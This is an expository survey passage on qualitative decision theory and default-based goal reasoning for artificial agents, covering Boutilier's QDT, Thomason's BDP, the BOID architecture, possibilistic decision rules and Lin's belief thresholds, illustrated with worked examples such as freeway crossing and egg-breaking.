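Cholvy and Garion (2003), in *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents*, object that under Boutilier's notion of control, an agent that can make a proposition true can also make it false, so an agent that can sand a door can also "unsand" it. In their example, a user wants the door lacquered if it is sanded and not lacquered if it isn't, and the door is already sanded. Because Boutilier's definition treats the sanding as changeable, the agent's only goal is to have the door lacquered exactly when it is sanded, which it could also achieve by unsanding the door and leaving it bare.

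They therefore specify separately whether the agent can make a proposition true and whether it can make it false. The agent can make "sanded" true but not false, so once the door is sanded that fact is fixed, and the agent should lacquer the door. The same change would help with any action that can't be undone, such as sending a letter or breaking a part.

Cholvy and Garion also extend the method to groups, where one agent's goals can depend on what another intends to do. Suppose the user wants a sanded door lacquered and an unsanded one covered with paper, but never both finishes. The door is unsanded and bare. One agent can lacquer it, and another can sand or paper it. Together they should give the door exactly one of the two finishes, but neither has a goal of its own yet, because the second agent might still sand the door. If the second agent commits to not sanding, its goal is to paper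 the door, and the first agent's goal is to leave the door unlacquered. The method needs a central authority that knows every agent's abilities and commitments, and it assumes all agents have the same beliefs.

Even a single agent may not know what it can control until it has made a plan, but it needs a goal before it can plan. Boutilier deals with this circle by letting the agent start with rough assumptions about its abilities. For instance, it may assume that it can both fetch an umbrella and arrange a lift. It passes the resulting goal to a planner, and if the planner finds that the agent can't do both, the agent adds that restriction and derives a new goal. Richmond Thomason later tried to combine reasoning about desires and planning in a single formalism.

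### Optimistic and cautious goals

CK-goals work well when the agent knows, or expects by default, the value of every variable outside its control. Suppose instead that the robot has no information about clouds or rain. In the best world, it is dry and the user has no umbrella, so the robot's CK-goal is to leave the umbrella at home. If it rains, the user gets the worst outcome.

Without probabilities, the robot can only compare the possible outcomes of each action.

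| Action | If it rains | If it stays dry | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the umbrella | second | third | second | third |
| leave it | fourth | first | first | fourth |

An optimistic agent follows the maximax rule. It chooses the action with the best possible outcome, so it leaves the umbrella. A cautious agent follows the maximin rule. It chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad, so it takes the umbrella. In larger problems, an action is a complete choice of values for the controlled variables, and its possible outcomes are all the worlds that fit both that choice and UI(KB). If several actions tie for best, a proposition is an optimistic or cautious goal only if every tied action guarantees it.

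Boutilier chose these rules because they need only an ordering of outcomes. Other well-known rules for choosing without probabilities need numerical utilities. Two examples are minimax regret, which minimises the largest amount by which the agent could fall short of the best choice for the actual weather, and Laplace's rule, which treats every possibility as equally likely. Under both rules, the recommended choice can change even when the user's ranking stays the same. If the four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 5 and 0, from best to worst, both rules favour taking the umbrella, but if they are worth 10, 3, 2 and 0, both favour leaving it.

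An optimistic action is easier to compute than a cautious one. An agent with n controlled variables can build an optimistic action one variable at a time, checking at each step that one of the best worlds is still possible, which takes about n tests. To find a cautious action, the agent may have to compare the worst outcomes of all 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for twenty variables.

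Boutilier thinks that optimism may be sensible if a cooperative partner controls the unknown variables, and that caution suits a game against an opponent. The weather is neither a partner nor an opponent, so he suggests that a cautious agent should at least break ties by choosing the action whose best outcome is better. If some action guarantees one of the best worlds, every cautious choice does too, so caution doesn't lead to a worse outcome.

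However, tie-breaking doesn't stop a cautious agent from rejecting an action that has a slightly worse worst case but is much better in every other case. The cautious rule can also overlook risks, because it considers only the possibilities that the default rules leave open. Boutilier was aware that acting on defaults as if they were certain can be dangerous.

### When an observation is worth making

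The robot may be able to look at the sky before it decides about the umbrella. Boutilier divides the variables outside the agent's control into those it can observe, such as clouds, and those it cannot, such as whether it will rain later. For a cautious agent, observing a variable has value if

- UI(KB) does not already settle whether the variable is true or false, and
- at least one of the two answers would mean that an action that is now a best cautious choice no longer is.

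A cautious robot with no information plans to take the umbrella. If it sees a clear sky, it can rule out rain and leave the umbrella at home, so looking has value. If it sees clouds, it expects rain and keeps to its plan. An optimistic robot plans to leave the umbrella at home, and only clouds would change its plan. In general, good news changes the decisions of cautious agents and bad news changes those of optimistic ones.

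Boutilier adds that no observation is certain to change the agent's decision, because one of the possible results may confirm it. This is always true for an optimistic agent, but it can fail for a cautious agent with three options. Suppose a light jacket is tolerable in any weather, a raincoat is ideal in rain but unbearable in sunshine, and a T-shirt is the reverse. A cautious agent that doesn't know the weather will choose the jacket. Once it learns the weather, it will switch to the raincoat or the T-shirt.

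Observations can also be valuable together even when each is worthless alone. Suppose a robot can take a short corridor with two doors or a longer route with no doors. The corridor is better if both doors are open and worse if either is closed. Checking only one door can't change a cautious robot's decision, since the other might still be closed, but checking both can. Boutilier therefore treats value as a property of sets of observations.

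A cautious agent compares two observations by how good its worst outcome could become after the more favourable answer to each. This comparison leaves out how likely that answer is and how much money or effort the observation takes. In standard decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, which the agent can weigh against the price of a phone call or the effort of a trip down the corridor. Boutilier's test can show that a phone call might change the decision, but not whether the call is worth making.

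A more serious problem comes from the requirement that UI(KB) leave the variable unsettled. UI(KB) includes default beliefs, so the agent never sees any value in checking something it already expects, although an observation that corrects a mistaken default could be just as useful as one made where the agent has no expectation. If coffee machines normally work, a robot has no reason under this test to ring ahead before crossing the building, even if the call is free and the walk takes twenty minutes.

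### Actions, causes and time

Boutilier called his account of action naive. His actions only switch a single variable on or off, without the preconditions, side effects and uncertain results of real actions. The logic also doesn't represent which variables the agent controls, so the agent can't reason within QDT about how it might gain or lose an ability. Goals are limited to what the agent can achieve in one step, though he allows that step to combine several simpler actions.

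Time appears only implicitly, through the difference between the facts before the agent acts and the worlds it could bring about. This can lead to errors when the agent derives its goals more than once. Suppose the thermostat robot turns the heating up by mistake. The next time it derives its goals, it finds a high setting and applies its rule that a high setting normally means the user wants the office warm. It therefore treats its own mistake as evidence of what the user wants. To avoid this, the robot would need a record of who changed the setting and when.

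QDT also has no causal structure. Boutilier warns that any default rule linking something the agent controls to something else must describe evidence, not causation. A high thermostat setting may be a sign of rain, but turning the thermostat up does not make rain more likely. The agent avoids confusing the two because it works out its expectations before it considers what to change.

In a footnote about the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, Boutilier describes a case that needs the opposite order. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent that believes the other player reasons as it does has two defaults: if it cooperates, the other normally cooperates, and if it defects, the other normally defects. Before the agent chooses, neither default applies, and it should defect under both the optimistic and the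 cautious rule. If it instead applies the defaults to each option in turn, it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and chooses to cooperate.

If the office robot did the same with its thermostat, it would expect rain as a result of turning up the heating. The rules about the thermostat and the other player have the same form in QDT, so whoever writes them has to decide separately when the agent should apply each one. Pearl's causal graph removes the need for that decision in the thermostat's case, because it has no arrow from the heating to the weather.

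## Desires as defeasible reasons in planning agents

Boutilier's agent passes its goal to a planner and derives a new one only if it can't carry out the plan. But people often drop goals that they could achieve. Someone who has long wanted to see five cities on one holiday may find while planning that the trip costs too much and involves too many days on trains, and give up two of the cities. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010), a later version of a 2000 paper, uses a similar example to argue that agents should reason about their desires and plans together. Thomason's system treats desires as default rules, like "birds normally fly", and does not order worlds. Desires can conflict with beliefs and with one another.

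### Wishes and wants

Thomason begins with belief. Suppose you asked your daughter to turn off the porch light. You have a reason to believe that it is off, because you asked her, and a reason to believe that it is still on, because it was on when you last saw it. Both beliefs are prima facie, meaning that they carry some weight but can give way to other reasons. Because your daughter is reliable, you conclude that the light is off. This all-things-considered belief affects what you do next, since you will not plan to turn off a light that you believe is already off.

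Thomason likewise divides desires into wishes, which are prima facie, and wants, which survive deliberation. Only wants become goals. A wish for a long holiday may conflict with a belief (you can't get time off work) or with another wish (you would like to save money this year). A wish for a nap may conflict with an earlier decision to catch a plane.

Thomason formalises this with default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default rule lets the agent infer C from A as long as C is consistent with the rest of its conclusions. The agent applies its rules until no more apply, and the resulting set of conclusions is an extension. Conflicting rules can produce several extensions. The porch light example has two extensions, one with the light on and one with it off, and the logic provides no way to choose between them. Unlike System Z, it also does not give specific rules priority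 over general ones. If Boutilier's firm wants prompt delivery but no delivery to overdue accounts, an overdue account produces one extension in which the robot delivers and another in which it does not.

Thomason's agent has separate rules for beliefs and desires, and a single extension can contain conclusions from both. For example, the agent may believe that coffee is available, that places with coffee have decaf, and that it must order decaf to get it. It would also like decaf if there is coffee. In its only extension, the agent orders and drinks decaf.

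### How beliefs limit desires

Mixing beliefs and desires can lead to wishful thinking, in which an agent believes something because it wants it to be true. Suppose a hiker expects rain, believes that rain will make them wet, and would rather stay dry. If belief rules and desire rules had equal standing, then in one extension the hiker would walk through the rain and stay dry.

Thomason therefore gives beliefs priority. Let T be the conclusions the agent has reached so far. A desire rule "if A, I would like C" applies only if

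- T implies A,
- the agent's final conclusions do not include not-C, and
- there are no belief rules whose conditions follow from T and whose conclusions, together with T, imply not-C.

Once the hiker expects rain, the belief that rain will make them wet rules out the wish to stay dry. In the only extension, it rains and the hiker gets wet.

Wishful thinking can still occur when the agent has no relevant belief. Suppose it would like decaf and believes it can have decaf only if decaf is available, but has no belief about whether it is. Nothing contradicts the wish, so "I have decaf" enters the extension, and the belief rule then yields "decaf is available". Thomason defends this conclusion as a description of the best outcome compatible with the agent's beliefs, but accepts that it is of little use without information about how to achieve that outcome.

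His full system, BDP (for belief, desire and planning), adds a test:

1. The agent forms an extension from its belief and desire rules. In simple cases, this provides the initial situation and the goals that a classical planner needs.
2. It adds a plan, which is a list of actions.
3. It sets the desire rules aside and works out what follows from its beliefs and the plan alone. The plan passes only if the agent reaches all the same conclusions.

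The plan to order decaf passes if the agent believes that decaf is available and that ordering it will get the agent decaf. If the agent has no belief about availability, "I have decaf" does not follow in step 3, so the plan fails. Thomason checks whether the agent's own actions would bring the goal about, whereas Boutilier relies on a list of variables that the agent controls.

The test is strict because a plan must secure every goal in the extension. Suppose a robot would like to deliver part A and part B but knows only where A is. Both wishes enter the extension, and no plan is sure to deliver B, so no plan passes, including the plan to deliver A alone. If the robot believed that it could not deliver B, this belief would in step 1 defeat the wish to deliver B, and the robot would deliver A. It therefore does worse when it is unsure whether it can deliver B than when it believes it cannot.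 Thomason acknowledges that an agent with incomplete information may have few plans or none, as in classical planning, and suggests adding actions that gather information.

Thomason also found a case in which the agent tries to change the present. In a world of toy blocks, an agent can't move block A while block B is on top of it. So if the agent moves A to the table, B can't have been on A beforehand. An agent that doesn't know where B is, and wishes that B were not on A now, could therefore plan to move A to fulfil that wish. Thomason thought the solution was probably to represent causes explicitly, as Pearl's causal graph does.

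### Choosing between extensions

The wet hiker would like to change into dry clothes, but that requires walking home, which adds two hours of walking that the hiker would like to avoid. In one kind of plan, the hiker walks home and changes. In the other, the hiker continues in wet clothes. BDP does not determine which is better. Thomason leaves that to a direct comparison of their drawbacks, perhaps with numerical utilities.

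Comparing extensions by their value is a mistake if they differ in what the agent believes. If you want the porch light off, the extension in which it is already off is more pleasant and requires no effort, but that is no reason to believe the light is off. Thomason recommends choosing the most likely beliefs first and then the best plan given those beliefs. This method still leaves out risk, because BDP ignores any possibility that contradicts the agent's beliefs. He considers ignoring such possibilities appropriate only where the consequences of a false assumption are bearable.

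In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, Thomason (2011) wrote that he was "not altogether happy" with the theory, though he still thought that logic could help explain how desires become practical goals. In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason divide this process into three stages: desires and perceived opportunities produce provisional goals, a planner looks for ways to achieve them, and the agent decides which plans to adopt. They concentrate on the first, which they think researchers have neglected.

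Wassel and Thomason follow the philosopher John Horty's account of reasons and treat motives as default rules with priorities. A simple robot might recharge only when its battery falls below 50%, so it would pass a charging station with its battery at 90% even if it had nothing else to do. Wassel and Thomason instead suggest the rule "if the battery is not full, it is desirable to charge it soon", with a priority that rises as the charge falls.

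In their main example, a traveller who brushes their teeth every night unpacks in a hotel and finds they have forgotten their toothpaste. Brushing requires toothpaste, so the traveller derives a desire for toothpaste with the same priority as the desire to brush. They start to plan a purchase, but they don't know where to find a drugstore and have no time to look. The failed plan leaves them with a new desire to know where a drugstore is. When they later walk past one, they recognise the opportunity, complete the plan and buy the toothpaste. A classical planner would have kept nothing from the failed attempt, because it adopts subgoals only as part of a complete plan.

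The new desire stays linked to the one that produced it and lapses if the original desire does. This link could also help with the pair of shoes, because an agent that wants the left shoe only as part of a pair would stop wanting it once it gave up on the pair.

Priorities do not help with compromises, however. Wassel and Thomason describe a dieter who is equally drawn to a slice of cheesecake and to keeping to the diet. One extension contains the cheesecake and the other the diet. A low-calorie dessert might be a sensible compromise, but it appears in neither extension because the dieter has no desire for it. An ordering of worlds could rank it above both. Wassel and Thomason leave this problem open and suggest that solving it may require fundamental changes to the treatment of desires as defaults.

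### Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

An agent that works among people also has duties and earlier decisions to consider. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed an agent with four sets of rules, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) describe their work as an extension of Thomason's BDP. Intentions are decisions the agent has already made, and they make its behaviour more stable. Obligations are rules the agent can break, because two of them may conflict or a stronger motive may override one.

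The agent starts with the facts it has observed. It then repeatedly applies the highest-priority rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion is new and does not contradict anything it has already concluded. When no more rules apply, it passes the result to a planner.

The order of priority determines the agent's type. There are 24 possible orders, and Broersen and colleagues consider the six that put beliefs first, which they call realistic. A realistic agent does not plan to stay at a hotel it believes is full, even if it would like a room there. Among these six, social agents put obligations before desires, and selfish agents do the reverse. Stable agents put intentions before both.

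In one example, a person intends to go to a conference and would like to stay in a luxury hotel, but anyone who goes is obliged not to stay in one. The result depends on whether obligations or desires take priority.

| Step | Stable social agent | Stable selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order after beliefs | intentions, obligations, desires | intentions, desires, obligations |
| First rule applied | go to the conference | go to the conference |
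| Second rule applied | no luxury hotel | luxury hotel |
| Rule that can no longer apply | the desire for luxury | the obligation to avoid it |

A label such as "social" does not guarantee how the agent will behave. Suppose the order after beliefs is obligations, desires, intentions, which also makes the agent social. The obligation does not apply at first because the agent has not yet reached its intention to go to the conference. The agent therefore adopts the luxury hotel and then the conference. By then the obligation contradicts what the agent has already concluded, so the agent breaks it even though obligations rank above desires.

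A realistic agent can think wishfully for the same reason. For example, it may intend to go to the conference, want to travel cheaply, and believe that going will be expensive. If desires come before intentions, it concludes that its travel will be cheap before it considers the conference. When it then adds the conference, it can no longer conclude that the trip will be expensive. If intentions come before desires, it first concludes that the trip will be expensive and then drops the wish to travel cheaply.

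A fuller version of BOID builds several complete extensions before choosing one. Broersen and colleagues justify this with an example from Dignum and colleagues, in which Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris but can't do both. If he decides against Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable. This duty arises only after Al has decided against Bob's task, so he can't weigh it properly unless he works out all the consequences of each choice first.

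### Reasoning back from a purpose

Jan Broersen helped design the architecture but later criticised it. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, object that default rules suit only reactive behaviour, which starts from observed facts. Desires and obligations instead concern future outcomes the agent wants to bring about.

Pandžić and colleagues give the example of an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The original BOID would have the rules "if you promised, meet your friend" and "if a child is drowning, help". Giving the second rule a higher priority produces the right action but does not explain it. They replace these rules with ones that state purposes: "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break promises, meet your friend". The agent ranks saving lives above keeping promises, which explains why it should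 help. Someone still has to supply this ranking, but it can also cover other emergencies without a separate priority for each.

The agent reasons backwards from a purpose to the steps it requires, which is a form of abductive reasoning. If it wants dinner, it works out that it must buy pasta, and that to buy pasta it must go to the supermarket. It then stores the plan as intentions in the forward direction: go to the supermarket, buy pasta if there, and have dinner if it has bought pasta. The agent still uses forward rules for beliefs and for carrying out plans.

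Pandžić and colleagues also apply their method to Thomason's decaf example. The agent's belief becomes "in order to have decaf, decaf must be available", so the wish for decaf no longer implies that there is any. The agent forms a conditional intention to have decaf if it is available, and acts on that intention only when it learns that there is some. If it believes that there is none, it forms an intention not to have decaf. BDP's planning test already prevented the agent from falsely concluding that decaf was available, but left it without even a conditional plan.

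### Goals and intentions from one list

Many planning agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, inspired by the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which the designer specifies desires and intentions separately. In *The rationale behind the concept of goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016) derive both from a single list of acceptable outcomes, ranked from best to worst. For example, Alice would most like to visit John on Saturday. If she can't, she would like to visit her parents, and if she can't do that either, she would like to watch a film at home.

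They use this list to define four attitudes. The agent's desires are all the acceptable outcomes, and its goal is the best of them. Its intention is the best outcome that does not conflict with its beliefs, and its social intention is the best one that also breaks no norm. In Alice's case, the conflicting belief might be that John is away, and the norm might be a court order that confines him to his home and forbids visitors.

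| | John is free to see her | John is away | Visits are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | all three outcomes | all three outcomes | all three outcomes |
| Goal | visit John | visit John | visit John |
| Intention | visit John | visit parents | visit John |
| Social intention | visit John | visit parents | visit parents |

Such a list provides a second-best option, which a classical planning goal lacks. The user has to think of the alternatives in advance, but Governatori and colleagues prove that the computation has only linear complexity, so doubling the size of the problem roughly doubles the work.

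If two lists conflict, the agent needs to know which takes priority. Suppose Alice has a second list for when John is ill: don't visit him, or failing that, keep the visit short. If the Saturday list takes priority, "don't visit John" is no longer one of her desires, and her goals are to visit him and keep the visit short. If neither list takes priority, neither produces a goal.

Governatori and colleagues also let an agent derive one goal from another using its beliefs. If Alice has the goal of going to Madrid and believes that Madrid is in Spain, she can acquire the goal of going to Spain. Pandžić and colleagues warn against deriving goals from everything the agent expects to follow from its goal. A patient who wants a tooth filled may expect the treatment to hurt, but does not want the pain. If an agent treated the pain as a goal, it might reject an anaesthetic.

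## Weighing likelihood against desirability without numbers

An agent that uses Boutilier's QDT works out what it expects and then acts as if those expectations were certain. Boutilier gave an example in which this leads to a dangerous decision. Suppose an agent has the default rule that people who run across the freeway normally reach the other side safely. Running gets it to its destination five minutes sooner than walking to a crosswalk, and it prefers to arrive sooner. It assumes that it will get across safely, so it runs.

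A sensible agent would weigh the five minutes against the risk of an accident. QDT can't do this, however many preferences and default rules the user supplies. The preference ordering ranks an early arrival above a late one and both above an accident, and the normality ordering makes an accident surprising. Both orderings are the same whether the chance of an accident is one in a hundred or one in a billion, and whether the accident causes a bruise or death.

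To decide whether a risk is worth taking, an agent has to compare degrees of likelihood with degrees of desirability. The assumption that it can do so is called commensurability. Pearl made this assumption by measuring both in powers of the same ε. Boutilier did without it because nothing in the user's statements connects the two orderings.

### When it is safe to act on defaults

Boutilier worked out how much an agent can lose by acting on its defaults. For this purpose he supposed that the user has numerical probabilities and utilities, even though the agent does not know them. Let

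- e be an upper limit on the probability that the agent's default beliefs are wrong,
- d be the smallest gap in utility between neighbouring levels of the preference ordering, and
- R be the gap between the best level and the worst.

If the defaults hold, the agent's choice leads to one of the best worlds it can reach, which is better by at least d than the result of any action that does not. If the defaults fail, its choice may be worse than the alternative by as much as R. In expected utility, its choice is therefore at least as good as any such alternative if

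d(1 − e) ≥ eR

Even if this condition fails, the agent's choice falls short of the best action by no more than eR.

In the freeway example, we can measure utility in minutes. An early arrival is worth 0, using the crosswalk is worth −5, and an accident is worth −R, so d is 5. Let the chance of an accident be 0.01.

| | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| d(1 − e) | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| eR | 1 | 100 |
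| Does the condition hold? | yes | no |
| Expected utility of running | −1 | −100 |
| Expected utility of the crosswalk | −5 | −5 |

The agent runs in both cases. If the time lost to an accident is at most 100 minutes, running is the right choice. If it is 10,000 minutes, about a week, the agent does worse by 95 minutes on average. If the accident is fatal and the user would lose forty years of life, R is about 21 million minutes, and the condition holds only if the chance of an accident is below about one in 4.2 million.

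The condition is hard to meet in other ways too. The probability e covers all the default beliefs together, so if the agent relies on ten independent beliefs that are each wrong one time in a hundred, e is nearly 0.1. The gap d shrinks whenever the user adds a finer distinction. A preference worth half a minute would reduce d to 0.5, which is too small even when R is 100, although running would still be the right choice.

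The guarantee also does not cover ties. If running saved no time, the agent would expect equally good results from the freeway and the crosswalk, and would be equally willing to use either.

Boutilier accepted that it would be unreasonable to require every set of preferences and defaults to meet this condition. He thought his method had some appeal anyway, partly because people usually consider the consequences of a mistake when they state a default. Someone is unlikely to tell a robot that freeways are normally safe to cross if they know it will act on that rule. But the same rule could be harmless if, for example, the robot only uses it to predict whether a colleague will arrive on time.

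He also suggested that an agent could learn about trade-offs from commands. Suppose a user sends a robot for coffee and tells it to run across the street instead of using the crosswalk, to save three minutes. The robot can infer that running is also worth the risk when it has to meet a courier deadline. The user has shown, without giving any numbers, that saving three minutes matters more than this particular risk. The robot can't infer from the command whether to run across a busier street or run to save less time.

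### Putting likelihood and desirability on one scale

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade accepted commensurability but tried to keep the rest of the method ordinal. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, describe the two rules that resulted. Each state s has a degree of possibility π(s), from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully expected. Each outcome has a utility u, also between 0 and 1. An action then has two values:

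pessimistic value = the minimum, over all states s, of max(1 − π(s), u(outcome in s))

optimistic value = the maximum, over all states s, of min(π(s), u(outcome in s))

A bad outcome in state s can lower the pessimistic value no further than 1 − π(s), so the less possible the state is, the less it can lower the value. If every state has a possibility of either 0 or 1, the pessimistic rule is the same as maximin, the rule that Boutilier's cautious agent follows.

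Suppose arriving early has a utility of 1, using the crosswalk 0.8 and having an accident 0. If an accident has a possibility of 0.3, running has a pessimistic value of 0.7, so a pessimistic agent uses the crosswalk. If the possibility is 0.1, running has a pessimistic value of 0.9, so the agent runs. An optimistic agent runs in both cases because arriving early is fully possible.

Unlike QDT, the pessimistic rule can therefore keep an agent off the freeway even when it expects to get across. But the user has to make an odd comparison, judging whether their confidence that there will be no accident is higher or lower on the scale than the value of arriving by the crosswalk. Fargier and Perny show that the answer can change the decision. In their example, one state has a possibility of 1 and another has 0.5. Action f leads to the best of four outcomes in the first state and the worst in the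 second, while action g leads to the second-best in the first and the third-best in the second.

| Utilities of the four outcomes, best to worst | Pessimistic value of f | Pessimistic value of g | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | f |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | g |

Both rows have the same states and rank the outcomes in the same order. The choice differs only because the utilities are below 0.5 in the first row and above 0.5 in the second.

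The pessimistic rule is also insensitive to how bad an unlikely outcome is. If an accident has a possibility of 0.1, running has a value of 0.9 whether the accident has a utility of 0 or 0.6, so the agent will risk death as readily as a bruise. Expected utility doesn't have this problem, and neither does Pearl's version, where a bad enough outcome can outweigh any finite degree of surprise.

### Preparing for the worst

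Maximin does not need a common scale, because it ignores likelihood once an agent has decided which states are possible. In *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996) ask what kinds of behaviour maximin can produce. They describe an agent by its policy, which specifies what it would do for every set of states it might consider possible. They look for conditions under which some assignment of utilities would make a maximin agent follow the same policy.

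If there are only two actions and the policy always selects one of them, the policy only needs to be closed under union. This means that if the agent would take the same action given either of two sets of possible states, it would also take that action given the two sets combined. For example, the policy of wearing a sweater if you know it is cold, or if you know it is either cold or mild, but not otherwise, is closed under union. The following utilities produce it.

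| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| No sweater | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If it may be cold or mild, the worst result is 2 with a sweater and 1 without, so the person wears the sweater. If it may also be hot, the worst result with a sweater falls to 0, so they leave it off. Storing utilities instead of a full policy saves space, and the saving grows quickly with the number of states. For twenty states and two actions, a table of utilities has 40 entries, while a policy that lists an action for every set of possible states has over a million.

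Closure under union can conflict with maximising expected utility. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other kinds. He will eat an unmarked bar if he knows it is Swiss or American, and also if he knows it is Swiss or French. Closure under union requires him to eat it if it could be any of the three. But suppose Swiss chocolate is worth 3 to him, the others are worth −2 each, and all the possibilities are equally likely. Eating the bar is then worth 0.5 on average with two possibilities and about −0.33 with three, so an expected-utility maximiser would eat it in the first two situations and refuse it in the third.

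If there are more than two actions, the agent's choices must also imply a consistent ranking of bad results. Suppose an agent prefers skiing to walking in snow, prefers walking to skiing in rain, and chooses to walk when either snow or rain is possible. It evidently minds skiing in rain more than walking in snow. If it also minds jogging in warm weather more than skiing in rain, it must mind jogging in warm weather more than walking in snow.

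Boutilier's cautious agent applies maximin only to the states that its default rules leave open. Brafman and Tennenholtz report that this restriction allows no new behaviour, because plain maximin with suitable utilities can reproduce any policy of this kind. Their utilities depend on both the action and the state, so they can encode judgements about likelihood.

| | Road is clear | Car is coming |
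|---|---|---|
| Run | 3 | 2 |
| Use the crosswalk | 1 | 3 |

An agent with these utilities runs when it doesn't know whether a car is coming, because its worst result is 2 if it runs and 1 if it uses the crosswalk. It considers the accident possible but minds it less than a needless detour. It behaves exactly like an agent that dreads accidents but assumes the road will be clear. An observer could not work out from either agent's choices what it believed and what it wanted.

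### Reasons for and against

Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner wanted a method closer to how people explain simple decisions. In *Arguing for Decisions* (Bonet and Geffner, 1996), the user ranks goals by importance and labels each relevant circumstance as likely, plausible or unlikely. Some goals are positive, such as getting the newspaper, and others negative, such as getting wet. A goal provides a strong reason for or against an action if the action is likely to bring it about, and a weak reason if the action would only plausibly do so. The agent compares its actions on the most important goal first, and turns to less important goals only to break ties.

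Suppose an agent is curious about a dog that may be aggressive. Approaching would satisfy the agent's curiosity, which is a strong reason to approach. If it is plausible that the dog is aggressive, there is also a weak reason against approaching, because the agent might get hurt. Avoiding injury is the more important goal, so the agent keeps away. If the agent learns that aggression is unlikely, the reason against disappears and the agent approaches. The method is fast, and the agent can explain its decision by naming the goal that determined it.

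Bonet and Geffner's approach does not require the user to place importance and likelihood on a common scale. They thought that Pearl's approach, which does, demanded too much and also missed an obvious distinction. If the only goal has a desirability of +1, Pearl's method ranks an action that is likely to achieve it the same as one that has only an even chance, because both probabilities are of the same order of magnitude. With Bonet and Geffner's three labels, the agent prefers the action that is likely to succeed.

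Their method assumes, however, that an important goal always outweighs less important ones, unless the agent is unlikely to achieve it. An agent that considers an accident plausible will not cross the freeway, no matter how much time it could save. If it considers an accident unlikely, it will run across to save five minutes, even if the accident would be fatal.

Bonet and Geffner give a medical example of the same problem. A patient will die without treatment, and the only treatment has unpleasant side effects and is unlikely to work. The agent disregards the unlikely success, concludes that the patient will die either way, and recommends doing nothing to avoid the side effects. If success is plausible rather than unlikely, it recommends the treatment. Bonet and Geffner call the first recommendation unreasonable, but point out that the agent can detect such cases by checking whether a small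 change in one label would make a much more important goal decisive. This check shows that the decision needs another look, but the method cannot resolve it.

### The limits of a purely ordinal rule

Fargier and Perny proved that the options for an ordinal method that avoids these mistakes are limited. They consider rules under which the choice between two actions depends only on which action has the better outcome in each state. Given some mild further conditions, every such rule is what they call a lifting rule, which ranks action f above action g if the states where f does at least as well as g are more likely than the states where g does at least as well as f.

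This is like a weighted vote in which each state counts toward the action that does better there, and more likely states count more. On the freeway, a clear road counts toward running and an approaching car counts toward using the crosswalk. If the weights are probabilities, the agent runs whenever the road is more likely to be clear than not, even if the chance of an accident is 49%. The agent's mistake is therefore not unique to Boutilier's logic.

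Voting by probability can also lead to cycles. Suppose three states are equally likely, and three actions have the following outcomes.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | best | middle | worst |
| g | middle | worst | best |
| h | worst | best | middle |

Action f does better than g in two of the three states, g does better than h in two, and h does better than f in two. The agent prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, so whichever action it picks, it prefers another. Its strict preferences do not form a cycle if it judges how likely a set of states is by the set's most plausible member, as in a normality ordering.

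Dubois, Fargier and Prade had already studied lifting rules in *Decision-making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (1997), and called their result "rather negative". They use the well-known omelette example, in which a cook has broken several good eggs into a bowl and has one more that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the omelette, break it into a cup first, or throw it away. If the egg is fresh, breaking it straight into the omelette is best and throwing it away is worst. If it is rotten, the order reverses.

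Under a lifting rule, the cook should break the egg into the omelette if it is more likely to be fresh and throw it away if it is more likely to be rotten. If neither is more likely, all three actions are equally good. Breaking the egg into a cup never ranks above both alternatives, because in each state some other action is better. Yet the cup is the obvious precaution, since it takes only a little washing up and protects the whole omelette. Dubois, Fargier and Prade concluded that such rules are either very risky or indecisive. They left open whether another principle could produce a cautious but decisive ranking of actions from ordinal information alone.

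The theorem does not apply to maximin because maximin compares an outcome in one state with an outcome in another, such as a ruined omelette when the egg is rotten with a wasted egg when it is fresh. Lifting rules only compare outcomes within the same state. But maximin ignores how likely each possible state is, so a maximin agent that regards an accident as possible will use the crosswalk even if the chance of one is one in a billion.

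### A defence of everyday reasoning

Hanti Lin took a more favourable view of reasoning from plain beliefs. People reason this way all the time, as when they shop today because it is Saturday and the shop will be closed tomorrow. In *Foundations of Everyday Practical Reasoning* (Lin, 2013), an agent prefers action a to action b if it believes that a will turn out better. It also prefers a if it believes that, supposing the two outcomes differ, a will turn out better. This second test breaks the tie that Boutilier's agent faces when running saves no time. The freeway and the crosswalk then have different outcomes only if there is an accident, so the agent uses the crosswalk.

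Lin proved when this kind of reasoning agrees with expected utility. The agent's ranking of outcomes must match its utilities, and it must be sure only of things that have a probability of 1. In addition, whenever it believes something under a given supposition, the probability of that belief under the supposition must exceed

R / (R + d)

where R is the largest difference in utility between two outcomes and d is the smallest difference above zero. Apart from the borderline case, this is Boutilier's condition rearranged. Lin's theorem goes further because it also shows that the threshold is necessary. If an agent holds a belief that does not exceed it, there is some pair of actions that it will rank differently from expected utility.

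On the freeway, where d is 5, the threshold is about 0.952 if R is 100 and 0.9995 if R is 10,000. An agent that is 99% confident of crossing safely can treat this as a belief in the first case but not in the second. The confidence an agent needs before it relies on a belief therefore depends on what is at stake.

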